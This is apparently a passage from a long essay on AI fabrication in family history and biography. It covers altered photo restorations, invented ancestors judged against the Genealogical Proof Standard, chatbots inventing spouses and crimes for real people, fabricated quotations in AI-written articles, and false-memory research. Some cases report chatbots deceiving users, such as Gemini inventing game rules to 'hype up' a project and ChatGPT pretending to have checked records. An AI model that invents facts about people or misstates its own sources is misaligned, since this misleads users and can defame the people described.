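An image generator used to repair a family photograph can also change areas that had no damage, because it produces a new picture using the old one as a guide. Someone who repairs a scratch in ordinary editing software changes only the part they select.

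Myers's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* reproduces a comparison by Mark Thompson of the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy. The coalition has published rules for labelling AI-generated images. Thompson used a portrait of Margaret Thompson from about 1885. Around 2020, it had been converted to black and white in Photoshop, with the contrast improved and spots removed. In September 2025, he asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make the same three changes. In the resulting picture, Margaret's mouth, nose and neckline were different, an ear was distorted and her brooch was missing.

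The missing brooch may matter more than the altered nose, because genealogists use clothes and jewellery to date photographs and identify the people in them. If a descendant still owns the brooch, it could settle who the sitter was. A family that kept only the cleaned-up photograph would lose that clue without knowing it had existed.

Steve Little, who directs the AI programme at the US National Genealogical Society, compared a photograph of his grandfather, Warren Dean Lawrence, with an AI version of it. *AI Does Not “Restore” or “Repair” Photos* shows the two side by side and quotes Little, who wrote that the man on the left was his grandfather but "the man on the right is not." The page adds that the teeth differ and the eyes seem to have swapped places.

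Little made his comparison deliberately and kept the original. A case from October 2026 is more troubling because a stranger altered family portraits with AI and uploaded them. Taylor (2026), in *AI-Altered Family Photos*, interviewed a professional genealogist who had found the dramatically altered portraits of her grandparents on Find a Grave, a website where the public can add photographs to pages about the dead. Taylor reports that manipulated photographs are also appearing on FamilySearch and Ancestry, but gives no count.

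The genealogist noticed the false face because she knew what her grandparents looked like. A great-great-grandchild who finds the same page in fifty years won't know what they looked like, and may use the false face to identify people in other photographs.

### Where the cases fail the proof standard

Genealogists had rules for weighing doubtful evidence long before chatbots existed. The best known in the United States is the Genealogical Proof Standard, which the Board for Certification of Genealogists maintains. A conclusion about an ancestor must satisfy all five parts of the standard.

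| Part of the standard | What it asks of the researcher | Where a case fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably exhaustive research | Look in every source likely to answer the question | Bard named Lamphier's father, but the census search that should have come first was left to Seaver |
| Complete and accurate citations | Say exactly where each piece of information came from | The Beaton references lead to other men's wills, and the Boston pages contain no such marriage |
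| Analysis and correlation of the evidence | Judge how reliable each source is and compare it with the others | An invented reading or an altered portrait looks like an original record but is a later product |
| Resolution of conflicting evidence | Explain why one account is better than another | Gemini replaced Kurt with Leopold, and a wartime death with one in 1967, and never explained why |
| A soundly reasoned, written conclusion | Set out how the evidence leads to the answer | Every case fails here too, because the evidence for the answer is missing |

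Most of the cases fail several parts. The Muszkat answers, for example, also lack usable citations, because they name Yad Vashem without identifying a document in its archives.

The fifth part is the most likely to mislead a reader. Before chatbots, a clear and confident account of an ancestor usually meant that someone had done some research, although forgers were always an exception. A model can write such an account without doing the research, so good prose is now much weaker evidence that the earlier parts are sound. A genealogist should therefore start with the citations and read the narrative last.

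### How one error becomes four family trees

An invented ancestor can spread because genealogists share their work. Suppose Rosa's granddaughter adds Assunta to her online family tree. The website suggests the name to three other people researching the same family, and each of them accepts it. A fifth researcher then finds Assunta in four trees and takes this as strong confirmation.

Agreement among the four would be strong evidence if they had worked separately. If each had a 20% chance of getting the name wrong, the chance that all four were wrong would be only 0.16% (0.2⁴), and even then they would rarely choose the same wrong name. But if the other three copied the first, the chance that all four are wrong is still 20%. The AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had a milder form of this problem.

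The best evidence of how invented ancestors spread from one family tree to the next comes from an older case, since none of the AI cases above tracks this. Gustave Anjou sold fraudulent pedigrees to wealthy American families in the early twentieth century. Other compilers copied his work, and genealogists have been removing his inventions from family trees ever since. Robert Charles Anderson examined Anjou's methods in *We Wuz Robbed!* (1991). He found that most of the documents Anjou cited were real and that Anjou had reported their contents accurately, but that he occasionally invented a document to supply the connection his client was paying for.

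Anjou's pedigrees closely resemble the pattern in the Beaton and Boston cases, although he meant to deceive. He also had to write each one himself, and only rich customers could afford them. Anyone using an AI model can now get an invented ancestor in seconds, for free, without realising that it is invented.

The fifth researcher can protect herself by checking what record each tree cites instead of counting the trees. If all four lead back to the granddaughter's page, the researcher has only one source. She may still be unable to tell that the name came from a model, because people who copy a name from a tree seldom copy where it came from.

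## Reported cases in journalism and biography

People who ask a chatbot about themselves can check most of the answer from memory, while family historians have to find a record. Several writers have checked answers about themselves and published what they found. Like the genealogists' cases, their accounts show what kinds of detail models invent, but not how often they do so.

### A spouse and two children

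A columnist for the British magazine Prospect, apparently writing in 2023, repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT to write the columnist's biography. ChatGPT usually added a master's degree from Harvard and sometimes a PhD from MIT. The columnist had taught at both universities but had only a bachelor's degree.

When friends tried the same experiment, some of them notable academics, ChatGPT also inflated their achievements. It credited some with MacArthur "genius grants" they had not won, and several computer science teachers with a Nobel prize, though there is no Nobel for computer science. Nearly every biography included a spouse and two children, even when the person was single. Some ended with the subject's untimely death.

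The columnist traces each of these errors to the kind of biography people put online. Most of these biographies are about successful people, many are obituaries, and people who mention their families tend to be happy with them. The invented details are therefore typical of people who have biographies. Someone who knew the columnist had taught at Harvard would probably find a Harvard degree more believable than the truth. The typical detail also replaced an unusual fact a good biographer would have wanted to keep.

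One friend had recently divorced, but ChatGPT described her as married with two children. When the columnist questioned this, it replied that "further checking my records" showed she had announced her divorce on her blog in 2019. The columnist thinks ChatGPT had no information about her and was only constructing plausible sentences. The question may have prompted the new answer, since a person who queries a marriage probably has a reason. The column doesn't mention whether the blog post exists.

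Newer models are much better at this task, at least for people with public careers, as Monperrus found when he asked them about himself.

### Fintan O'Toole's other families

In July 2025, a well-known Irish journalist listed the relatives that ChatGPT and AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, had falsely attributed to him. *I have had more wives than Henry VIII* (O'Toole, 2025) lists six wives, several children and two siblings. O'Toole has had one wife and has two sons.

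| Invented relatives | Apparent origin |
|---|---|
| Siân Phillips as his wife, their daughters Kate and Patricia, and a son, Lorcan, with Karen Brown | The family of the actor Peter O'Toole |
| Eileen Flynn as his wife | His own column about his wedding, which mentions a teacher of that name |
| Dervla Murphy as his wife | Possibly Wikipedia, which had the same false claim until 2024 |
| Maya Jaggi and Aoife Moore as his wives | None known, though both are real writers |
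| Dervla Chambers as his wife, a daughter called Aoife, a brother called Ryan and a sister called Jade | None known |

The false claim that O'Toole married Flynn could have come from a simple misreading of his column. O'Toole and his wife had kept their register-office wedding secret because she taught in a Catholic school. To explain why, he wrote that less than six months before "our wedding", a convent school had fired another teacher, Flynn, because she was pregnant by a man she lived with but was not married to. A program that linked the wedding to the nearest woman's name would have identified Flynn as his wife.

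O'Toole expects AI to get better at avoiding mistakes like this, because they have a source. He is more worried by the relatives with no apparent source, and sees no logic in them. But they have some logic, since Jaggi, Moore and Murphy all write for a living, as he does, which makes each a plausible wife for a literary critic.

The siblings' names are a worse guess. O'Toole grew up in Dublin in the 1950s and 1960s, and he jokes that children called Ryan or Jade would not have survived in his neighbourhood. The names would suit a family a generation or two later. For family historians, a name typical of the wrong period is a good reason to doubt an ancestor.

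Nugent, in *Who Does Google AI Think You Are?*, replied the same day that the errors came from Google's summaries and that ChatGPT had become more cautious. O'Toole had named both systems, however, and his column isn't consistent about which one produced the siblings. Nugent's evidence was that ChatGPT had recently admitted it could find nothing credible about "Scronkfinkle", a name he had asked about in connection with AI. (It belongs to a sparrow in a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

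Asking about a famous journalist is a very different test, because Lindsey and colleagues found that a familiar name can suppress a model's default refusal to answer. ChatGPT could therefore have declined to answer questions about Scronkfinkle and still have invented a wife for O'Toole.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, with three sons and no criminal record. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that two brothers, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen, their father, was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. Holmen is represented by noyb, a non-profit organisation in Vienna that brings privacy cases, and its *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the answer in full.

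ChatGPT falsely said that Holmen had killed his children, but it got his town and the number and sex of his children right. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen also thought the age gap between them was roughly right. He was most afraid that somebody would read the answer and believe it, because some people think there is "no smoke without fire". The true details make people who know the family more likely to believe the false claim.

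Nobody has established where those details came from. Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and noyb conceded to the BBC that they could have influenced the answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* adds that the earlier questions were in the same chat, and that noyb has published only a screenshot of the answer. If Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his sons earlier, ChatGPT built an invented scene on details the user had supplied, as the imaginary reply did with Rosa's orange. If he hadn't, the model may have learned them in training.

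The match could also be luck. About one in eight families with three children has three boys, and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. A chatbot would still be unlikely to get every detail right by chance for any one person, but many people ask chatbots about themselves, and the rare answers that come close are the ones that make the news.

The murder is easier to explain as a typical detail, though this is a guess. People who ask "Who is" followed by a full name are mostly asking about somebody in the news, and private people are often in the news because of a crime or a tragedy. The answer also reads like a news summary, including the mention of a shocked local community. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder, so a mix-up with a namesake seems less likely. The Decoder contrasts this with the case of Martin Bernklau, a court reporter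 whom Microsoft's Copilot described as having committed crimes he had only reported on.

The Decoder later tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and none repeated the story. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* describes a more cautious answer, which mentioned business owners called Arve Holmen and acknowledged that they might not be the same person. By then ChatGPT could search the web, so these tests can't show how often the 2024 version would have accused him. noyb says the accusation had also appeared in other users' accounts, but it has not released the evidence.

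### The complaint and OpenAI's response

Holmen first complained to OpenAI, which sent him what noyb calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, and asked it to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust the model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked Datatilsynet to restrict the use of his data during the investigation and to consider a fine.

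OpenAI told the BBC that it was reviewing the complaint, and that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with online search. OpenAI also displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that a disclaimer can't cancel a legal duty to be accurate, and that false data may remain in the model even if users no longer see it.

The case then moved to Ireland. Under European data protection law, one national authority takes the lead on a company's cross-border cases, usually the one in the country where the company has its main European office. noyb had tried to prevent this by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly handled sales and that the company made its decisions about the model in the United States. By 30 June 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb's case log has no later entry, and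 in late November 2026 it still listed the complaint as pending.

### A rule written for records

The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. Under this article, personal data (information relating to an identifiable living person) must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible for it must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

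A bank can easily correct a wrong address in a customer's file, but Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, points out that a language model has no such file. He doubts that the GDPR's accuracy rule can work in its usual form. In an earlier case, noyb filed a complaint after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI responded that it could stop this only by blocking all information about the person.

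In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that a language model stores no personal data, and that people's rights therefore apply to the inputs and outputs of the whole system. Critics reply that if personal data comes out of a model, it must have been inside. That argument is good for a famous person's birthday, which a model can memorise, but much weaker for Holmen's supposed conviction, which as far as anyone can tell was in no source. Hamburg's approach would still let him object to the answer.

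The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint by another person, who had asked OpenAI for a copy of any of their data used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of its training data by person, but that it could search for a specific identifier and had found no instance of the person's email address. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The regulator asked the complainant whether this was satisfactory, received no response, and closed the case.

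The same remedy, filtering his name out of the training data, would do little for Holmen. It would leave a model with less information about him, and a model can invent a crime for someone who isn't in its training data. He needs a system that declines to answer or checks its answer against a source.

### Whether an invention is personal data

*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, asks whether the accuracy rule covers invented statements about identifiable people. It argues that such a statement may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional.

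Some limit of this kind is sensible, because without one the GDPR might require satire and novels to be accurate. If someone asks for a comic song in which Holmen is a pirate, no reasonable listener would take the lyrics as facts about him, and demanding accuracy would be absurd.

Language models can produce false information even about people who do not appear in the training data, for example when a user's prompt contains personal details. Pesch (2025) considers false facts about real people in a model's output contrary to the accuracy principle. Any narrower rule could perversely let people correct a wrong birthday that a model had copied but not a murder that it had made up.

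The two views probably lead to the same conclusion about Holmen, because nothing in the answer he received reads as fiction. They are more likely to differ on a "vivid" family history, which can look like either the story the user asked for or the record the reader expects.

According to Smith (2025) in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI*, the Californian lawyer JD Harriman suggested that a defence to a defamation claim would begin by asking whether people should believe that anything an AI states is a fact. Harriman also pointed out that ChatGPT had shown the answer only to Holmen, so it had not published the accusation to anyone else. Publication matters in defamation law, but noyb's complaint concerns data protection and doesn't depend on it.

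Harriman's first point has some force, because users know that chatbots make mistakes. But OpenAI argues in its defence that web search has made the answers more accurate, and accuracy would hardly matter if nobody took the answers as information. Courts may also be less forgiving than Harriman expects. August (2026), in *Bavarian Court Tells Gemini It Can’t Be A Real Boy*, reports a ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries.

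European regulators have not settled the matter. According to Chiara (2025), Italy's authority found OpenAI in breach of several GDPR provisions, including the accuracy principle, and fined it €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* reports that the court ruled the authority had no power to issue the decision, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had breached the GDPR. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final European one about ChatGPT's launch period. OpenAI did respond to some regulatory pressure, introducing a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023.

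Even a victory for Holmen would not help Rosa's family much. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, although member states may make their own rules about it.

### A hobby that changed in the retelling

Invented details also appear in articles, which readers expect someone to have checked. In one small example, Creative Collaboration's *Gemini lied to me about my hobby* (2026) reposted a column from the technology site Android Police in June. The columnist had used Google's Gemini to plan armies for Warhammer 40,000, a tabletop game played with painted miniatures. Gemini described a special rule that tied one army together, and the columnist built ideas around it before discovering that it didn't exist. When the columnist challenged it, Gemini replied that it had made up several rules to "hype up" the project.

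In the column, Gemini invented facts about a game, but nothing about the writer's life. Another website then published two articles that link to the column. One of them, *Google's Gemini AI Misrepresents User Hobbies*, changes the hobby to collecting model aeroplanes and says Gemini described planes the writer supposedly owned and an incident that never happened. It quotes the writer saying this, but the quotation is not in the column. It also quotes an AI ethics researcher and a Google spokesperson, neither of whom appears in the column.

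The companion article, *Google Gemini's False Claims About My Hobby Exposed a Critical Flaw*, does not name the hobby or quote the writer. It refers only to a user who asked about a topic they knew well.

Neither article discloses how it was written. A model probably had the column's headline but not its text. The headline mentions a hobby without naming it. One article also leaves the hobby unnamed, while the other adds a typical one, along with the kind of quotations a news story usually contains. That second article is a false report about AI inventing somebody's past, and it could easily end up in a list of genuine cases.

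### Experts who did not exist

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found the same problem on a larger scale at News-USA Today, a website unconnected with the newspaper USA Today. Over two months, the site had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist, including "Sarah Chen" and "Javier Morales", according to a June 2026 post by the EFF's Josh Richman on Techdirt's *Hallucinations* page.

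An EFF comment would have fitted some of the articles, such as one about police use of Flock cameras, but not others, such as one about a family's appeal over a son missing in Japan. Most news reports have room for an expert's comment, and a real organisation's name makes an invented expert more convincing, as a real archive's name did in the case of Peter Muszkat's father. Richman leaves open whether AI wrote the quotations. A person could have made them up, but five invented experts from one organisation in two months suggest an automated process.

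The site describes its reporting as based on "verifiable sources and public documents", but an editor who looked for these people on the EFF's website would not have found them. The EFF tried the site's listed contacts and received no answer. On 9 June, after those attempts, the site published another story, which quoted an invented EFF executive director.

### Who was there to notice

In most of these cases, the person or organisation described caught the error. O'Toole knew whom he had married, the EFF knew its own staff, and both could publish a correction that many people would read. The Warhammer writer discovered that the rule was false by looking for it elsewhere, which was possible because the game's rules are published.

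This kind of checking misses details that nobody has a reason to dispute. The Prospect columnist noticed the Harvard degree, but a stranger reading that biography would have had no reason to question it. A public correction also may not reach the systems that made the error. O'Toole worried that AI models would learn his joke about six wives as fact.

A newspaper editor can phone a reporter's source to check a quote. A family using AI to draft an obituary has no editor and often only a few days, and the one person who could have corrected the draft is dead. If the AI invents a line saying that their mother Rosa "always said the sea had given her a second life", each of her children may assume she said it to a sibling.

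## How suggested and invented details become memories

If an AI model invents a saying for Rosa's obituary, one of her children may remember hearing her say it a few years later. Psychologists were studying this long before chatbots existed, mostly because courts and therapists need to know how far to trust what people remember. Their experiments show that a false detail can become a *false memory*, a recollection of something that did not happen, or did not happen that way. They still disagree about how often this happens, partly because they disagree about what counts as remembering.

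### Memory as reconstruction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that memory does not keep an exact record of experience. *Remembering what did not happen* (Leo, Bruno and Proietti, 2025) summarises his view of remembering as a constructive process that adapts to a person's needs and produces errors. People keep parts of an event and rebuild the rest from what they know and expect.

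When people remember an event, they draw partly on a *script*, a general idea of what normally happens in a situation and in what order. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (Rosendaul, Su and Ceci, 2023) describes a study of children's visits to the doctor. Six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to report correctly that the doctor had checked their heart with a stethoscope, because they knew more about what such visits involve. But the same knowledge can lead a child to remember a stethoscope that the doctor never used. Typical details are the easiest to remember falsely, and they are also the details that language models tend to add.

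Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the most influential account of such errors, the source monitoring framework, in 1993. They proposed that people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. People tend to conclude that they lived through an event if the memory includes sights, sounds and a place, and that they imagined it or worked it out if the memory carries traces of mental effort. A false memory results when something a person imagined, read or heard has enough sensory detail and sense of place to be mistaken for experience.

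*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) reports that Johnson expected more of these errors when people have more imagery to draw on, when evidence against the event is hard to bring to mind, and when features of real events get mixed in. A vivid page about Rosa's crossing could create all three conditions. Her granddaughter was not on the ship, but the page could distort her memory of Rosa telling the story. After reading it a few times, she might remember Rosa mentioning the orange peel.

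### A stop sign and a yield sign

The *misinformation effect* is a change in someone's memory of an event caused by misleading information they receive afterwards. Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues first demonstrated it in the 1970s, and *False memories in forensic psychology* (Pérez-Mata and Diges, 2024) describes the standard experiment.

Participants first see a traffic accident at an intersection with a stop sign. They then read an account of the accident or answer questions about it. This material mentions a yield sign for one group, and a stop sign or just "a traffic sign" for the others. Finally, everyone is asked to choose between a stop sign and a yield sign based only on what they saw in the original event. People who had read about a yield sign chose it significantly more often than the others did.

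Researchers later tried to tell suggested details from real ones by measuring how confident people were, how quickly they answered, where they thought each detail came from and how they described it. Pérez-Mata and Diges conclude that none of these measures reliably separated the two. They add that people do reject a suggestion if it is too blatant to fit their other memories.

This experiment is a good model for many additions to a memoir, because the event is real and only a detail is wrong. The memoir reader is worse off in one respect. The people in the experiment had seen a stop sign and might still remember it when a yield sign was suggested, but someone who never knew what the weather was like on the quay has no memory to contradict an invented grey morning.

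### Lost in a shopping mall

In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to create a memory of a whole event. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 53. For each participant, a parent or adult sibling described three real events from the participant's early childhood and confirmed that the participant had never got lost in a mall at about age five. The researchers then wrote a fourth story in which the participant did get lost in a mall at that age. They used real details about where the family shopped and who usually went along, and always ended the story with an elderly woman finding the crying child.

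Participants read all four stories in a booklet and wrote what they remembered of each, or that they remembered nothing. Two interviews followed, each after one to two weeks. Six people (25%) reported a full or partial memory of getting lost. Loftus and Pickrell called this result an "existence proof" and did not offer it as an estimate for the general population.

Critics objected to the small sample and to the lack of clear rules for what made a memory "full" or "partial". Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, therefore repeated the study in Ireland with 123 participants and published their plans in advance. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought they might really have got lost. They counted a memory as full if the participant substantially remembered the event, though perhaps not every minor detail, and as partial if there was at least some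 element of remembering. Speculation alone ("I suppose my mam would have been upset") didn't count.

| Stage | Partial memories | Full memories | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written booklet | 16 | 2 | 15% |
| First interview | 19 | 5 | 19% |
| Second interview | 33 | 10 | 35% |

The booklet stage is the closest to reading a generated memoir. People read a short, plausible paragraph about their own childhood, and 15% reported remembering something of it before any interviewer had encouraged them. Some of those memories may have been real. Three participants reported remembering the event at the booklet stage, still said so after the second interview, and did not change their minds when they learned that the researchers had invented the story. Excluding these three participants would lower the final rate only from 35% to 33%.

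The interviews show how people can add their own details to a suggested memory. One participant, who had remembered nothing a week earlier, described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. The researchers' story had included an elderly woman, but the participant apparently added the skirt.

But most of the false memories were weak. People who had one rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for their true memories. After learning that one of the four stories was false, 85% of all participants identified it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Participants also claimed fewer memories than the coders found. Only 14% said they remembered getting lost, while another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened.

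Outsiders were easier to convince. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts about the false event to people acting as jurors. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reports that these jurors judged the speaker to be describing a real memory 39% of the time. A relative reading a memoir is in a similar position, and usually has more reason to trust the writer.

### Believing, imagining and remembering

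False memory rates in these experiments vary widely, partly because research teams define false memories differently. To address this, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, coded 423 transcripts from eight earlier studies in the same way.

They rated seven features: whether the participant claimed to remember, accepted the event, added details, described mental images, told a coherent story, showed emotion, and did not reject the memory. A report counted as a false memory only if the participant at least moderately accepted the event, added something to the suggestion, and described some imagery. Participants who denied remembering the event at the end of the interview were classified separately.

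| Category | What it required | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robust memory | High acceptance, with moderate detail and imagery | 11.1% |
| Full memory | Moderate acceptance, detail and imagery | 10.8% |
| Partial memory | Moderate acceptance, with any added detail and imagery | 8.5% |
| Accepted only | Some acceptance, but too little else to count as a memory | 23.0% |
| Rejected | Vivid images, but the person denied remembering | 10.4% |
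| No memory | No sign of acceptance or memory | 36.2% |

About 30% of participants therefore had a false memory by this definition, and more than half accepted the event to some degree.

Brewin and Andrews argue that even careful coding of this kind can fail to separate three judgments. A person may believe that an event happened, as someone might believe they went to New York at the age of two because the family has pictures of the trip. A person may have a *recollective experience*, such as a mental image of the event. And a person may be confident that the image is a true record. Brewin and Andrews use the term "full memory" only when a person has a recollective experience and trusts it.

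In a review of 22 sets of results from memory implantation studies, an average of 47% of participants reported some recollective experience, however vague, but only 15% seemed to have a full memory. The reviewers suspect that even 15% is too high, because participants often doubted memories that researchers had classed as clear. In one balloon-ride study, the researchers judged that 36% of participants had a memory of the event, but only 20% of participants said they had one.

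Gentler methods had much smaller effects. In some studies, people imagined a childhood event that they had rated as unlikely, such as breaking a window with their hand. In 11 of the 17 sets of results that tested this properly, imagining the event significantly strengthened people's belief that it had happened, but usually by no more than one point on an eight-point scale. Most people still thought the event had probably not happened.

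In *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) rejected the idea that 15% was an upper limit. They pointed out that a typical experiment involves a graduate student and a volunteer who meet a few times over a week or two, and that false memories become more common and richer with each interview, so more sessions would probably produce more of them. They also argued that 15% would be alarming even if correct, since regulators would quickly withdraw a drug that harmed people at that rate.

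Andrews and Brewin (2016), in *False Memories and Free Speech*, replied that these experiments are not mild, because a trusted relative appears to vouch for the event, sometimes with a doctored photograph as proof, while a therapist cannot claim to have been there. They also observed that the two sides' numbers are fairly close. Their 15% falls between the 11% of participants in the pooled analysis who had robust memories and the 22% who had either robust or full ones.

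The argument resumed after the Irish replication. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin reread the 43 transcripts that Murphy and colleagues had classed as false memories and looked for six core details of the invented story. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two. One in five of those with "full" memories, and 58% of those with "partial" ones, did not recall being lost. About half described something that might really have happened to them, such as getting lost somewhere else. Drouin and colleagues report that Andrews and Brewin thought the true rate of false memories could be as low as 4% after setting aside such cases.

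In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, Murphy and Greene (2025) objected to the choice of the six details. One was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory had mentioned. A simple count also gives the name of the shopping centre as much weight as the fact of being lost. Wade, Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that human memory is reconstructive, so false memories should be expected to contain pieces of real ones.

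Andrews and Brewin reasonably object to the claim that a third of people remembered the whole event, since someone who recalls only a kind old lady has not remembered getting lost. But their own figure of 4% is probably too low, because someone who draws on a real experience may still have formed a false memory. Estimates like these depend heavily on how researchers code people's accounts. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported false memories of committing a crime in 70% of the students they assigned to that condition. When Wade and colleagues recoded the same data, they found false memories in 26% to 30%.

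Both sides accept that some people come to remember events that never happened, and that the rate falls as the definition gets stricter. They also agree that many people believe a suggested event happened without remembering it, and that such beliefs can do harm. Believing without remembering matters most for family records, because people can pass on a mistake simply by believing it. If Rosa's granddaughter believes that Assunta wept on the quay, she will tell her own children so.

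### Filling the gap oneself

In all these experiments, somebody else supplied the false event. In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza tested whether people would also come to believe their own inventions. They used a method called *forced confabulation*. They showed children and college students a film clip, then asked about things that had not happened in it and required an answer to every question, even if participants had to make one up. A week later, people in every age group claimed to have seen some of the details they had invented, and children did so more than adults. Otgaar and colleagues class fabrication as an internal influence on memory and conclude that it has much the same effect as outside suggestion.

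Source monitoring may explain this. Right after the interview, people can remember the effort of thinking up an answer. Once that memory fades, they may be left with an image of the scene and no good reason to doubt it.

Zaragoza's group later found that when an interviewer confirmed a forced answer as correct, people were more likely to remember the invented detail as real and were more confident about it. Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza then made people invent whole episodes. Participants resisted strongly, and few had false memories after a week, but many included their inventions in their own accounts of the film eight weeks later.

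Given these findings, StorySage's practice of asking users about gaps works well only if "I don't remember" is an acceptable answer. Suppose a tool asks an old man what the weather was like on the day he emigrated. He guesses that it was raining, and the tool thanks him for such a vivid memory. The tool has now both pressed him to answer and confirmed his guess. Checking the chapter against the transcript would not identify the rain as a guess, because he did say it was raining. Testing whether a chatbot's questions have this effect in practice requires experiments with chatbots.

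### Stories, photographs and true details

In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Kimberley Wade compared doctored photographs with written text as forms of suggestion. They told 44 young adults that they had ridden in a hot air balloon as children. Some saw a false photograph of the ride, and others read a false description of it. Brewin and Andrews report the results.

| | False photograph | False narrative |
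|---|---|---|
| Any images, vague memories or speculation | 50% | 82% |
| Memories, leaving out mere images | 29% | 41% |

The narrative had a stronger effect on both measures. The second difference is only about three people if the groups were equal in size, so it could easily be due to chance. But other studies also suggest that narratives have the stronger effect. In a later experiment with 53 people who received both a photograph and a narrative, 67% reported some recollective experience when the narrative came first, compared with 41% when the photograph came first. And in the pooled analysis, the false memory rate reached 46.1% when a suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no picture of the event.

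A likely reason is that a picture fixes how the scene looked, which may not match the person's childhood memories. With a description, readers supply the faces, the clothes and the field from their own memories, and these details are so familiar that it is hard to recognise them as imagined. If so, a well-written memoir can plant false memories quite effectively.

Even genuine photographs can help false memories form. In 2004 Stephen Lindsay and colleagues falsely told 45 students that they had once put Slime, a gooey toy, in a teacher's desk at primary school. Some students also received their real class photograph from around that time, which did not show the prank.

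| | Story only | Story and real class photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Any images, vague memories or speculation | 46% | 78% |
| Memories, leaving out mere images | 23% | 65% |
| Average belief that it happened (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The photograph contained no evidence of the prank, yet the share of students with memories of it nearly tripled. It may have helped them picture the classroom and the teacher, giving them real details to include in a false memory. True details in the story itself can have a similar effect. Tammy Desjardins and Alan Scoboria used the same prank story with 44 students and added personal details, such as the name of the student's teacher, to some versions. With these details, 68% reported some experience of remembering the prank, compared with 36% without them.

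These two memory experiments resemble gap-filling confabulation more closely than any others. Renze's generated book and Rosa's page both mix true and false details in the way that produced the most false memories in Lindsay's students, although no one designed the book or the page to deceive.

### Which conditions a generated memoir meets

Researchers have identified several conditions that make people more likely to accept a false event or detail. Some of these conditions apply when a person rereads an AI-generated memoir.

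| Condition | Evidence | Rereading a generated memoir |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Of 20 people, 15% recalled getting lost in a mall and none recalled an enema | Present, because models tend to add typical details |
| A trusted source | Mostly indirect, from research on persuasion | Uncertain, because the reader may know that a machine wrote it |
| Repetition | False memories rose from 15% to 35% over three sessions | Families may reread a keepsake, but the sessions involved questioning |
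| Imagining | Among 65 students, 36% reported some recollection of a spilled punch bowl after imagining it, and 12% after just thinking about it | Likely with a vivid scene, but nobody tells the reader to do it |
| Delay | People accept misleading details more easily as the original memory fades | Present, because the events are often decades old |

The evidence that imagining an event can create a memory of it is weaker than it looks. Brewin and Andrews found that imagination exercises raised the number of memories that researchers identified, but not participants' own ratings of how well they remembered. Some researchers may have mistaken descriptions of imagined events for memories.

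*Fuzzy-trace theory*, the main rival to source monitoring, gives a second reason why delay matters: people store the exact details of an event separately from its general meaning, and the details fade faster. Pérez-Mata and Diges explain that plausible additions then become easier to absorb because they fit the meaning that remains. After ten years, Rosa's granddaughter may remember only that her grandmother gave up something precious for an orange on a ship, and the peel in the coat pocket fits that story well.

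The biggest assumption is that people trust a chatbot's account as they would a relative's. Participants in the mall study thought that the story came from a parent or another close relative who had been there, and Andrews and Brewin suspect that this deception, together with pressure to remember, produces most of the effect. Someone who asks a chatbot to write up their childhood knows that it was not there and is under no pressure to remember what it wrote. Both differences are reasons to expect lower rates of false memories than in the laboratory.

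However, he gave the chatbot most of the facts himself, and the chapter is in the first person throughout, so he may read it as his own account. His grandchildren may not know that a chatbot was involved, and so may take the chapter as their grandfather's eyewitness account.

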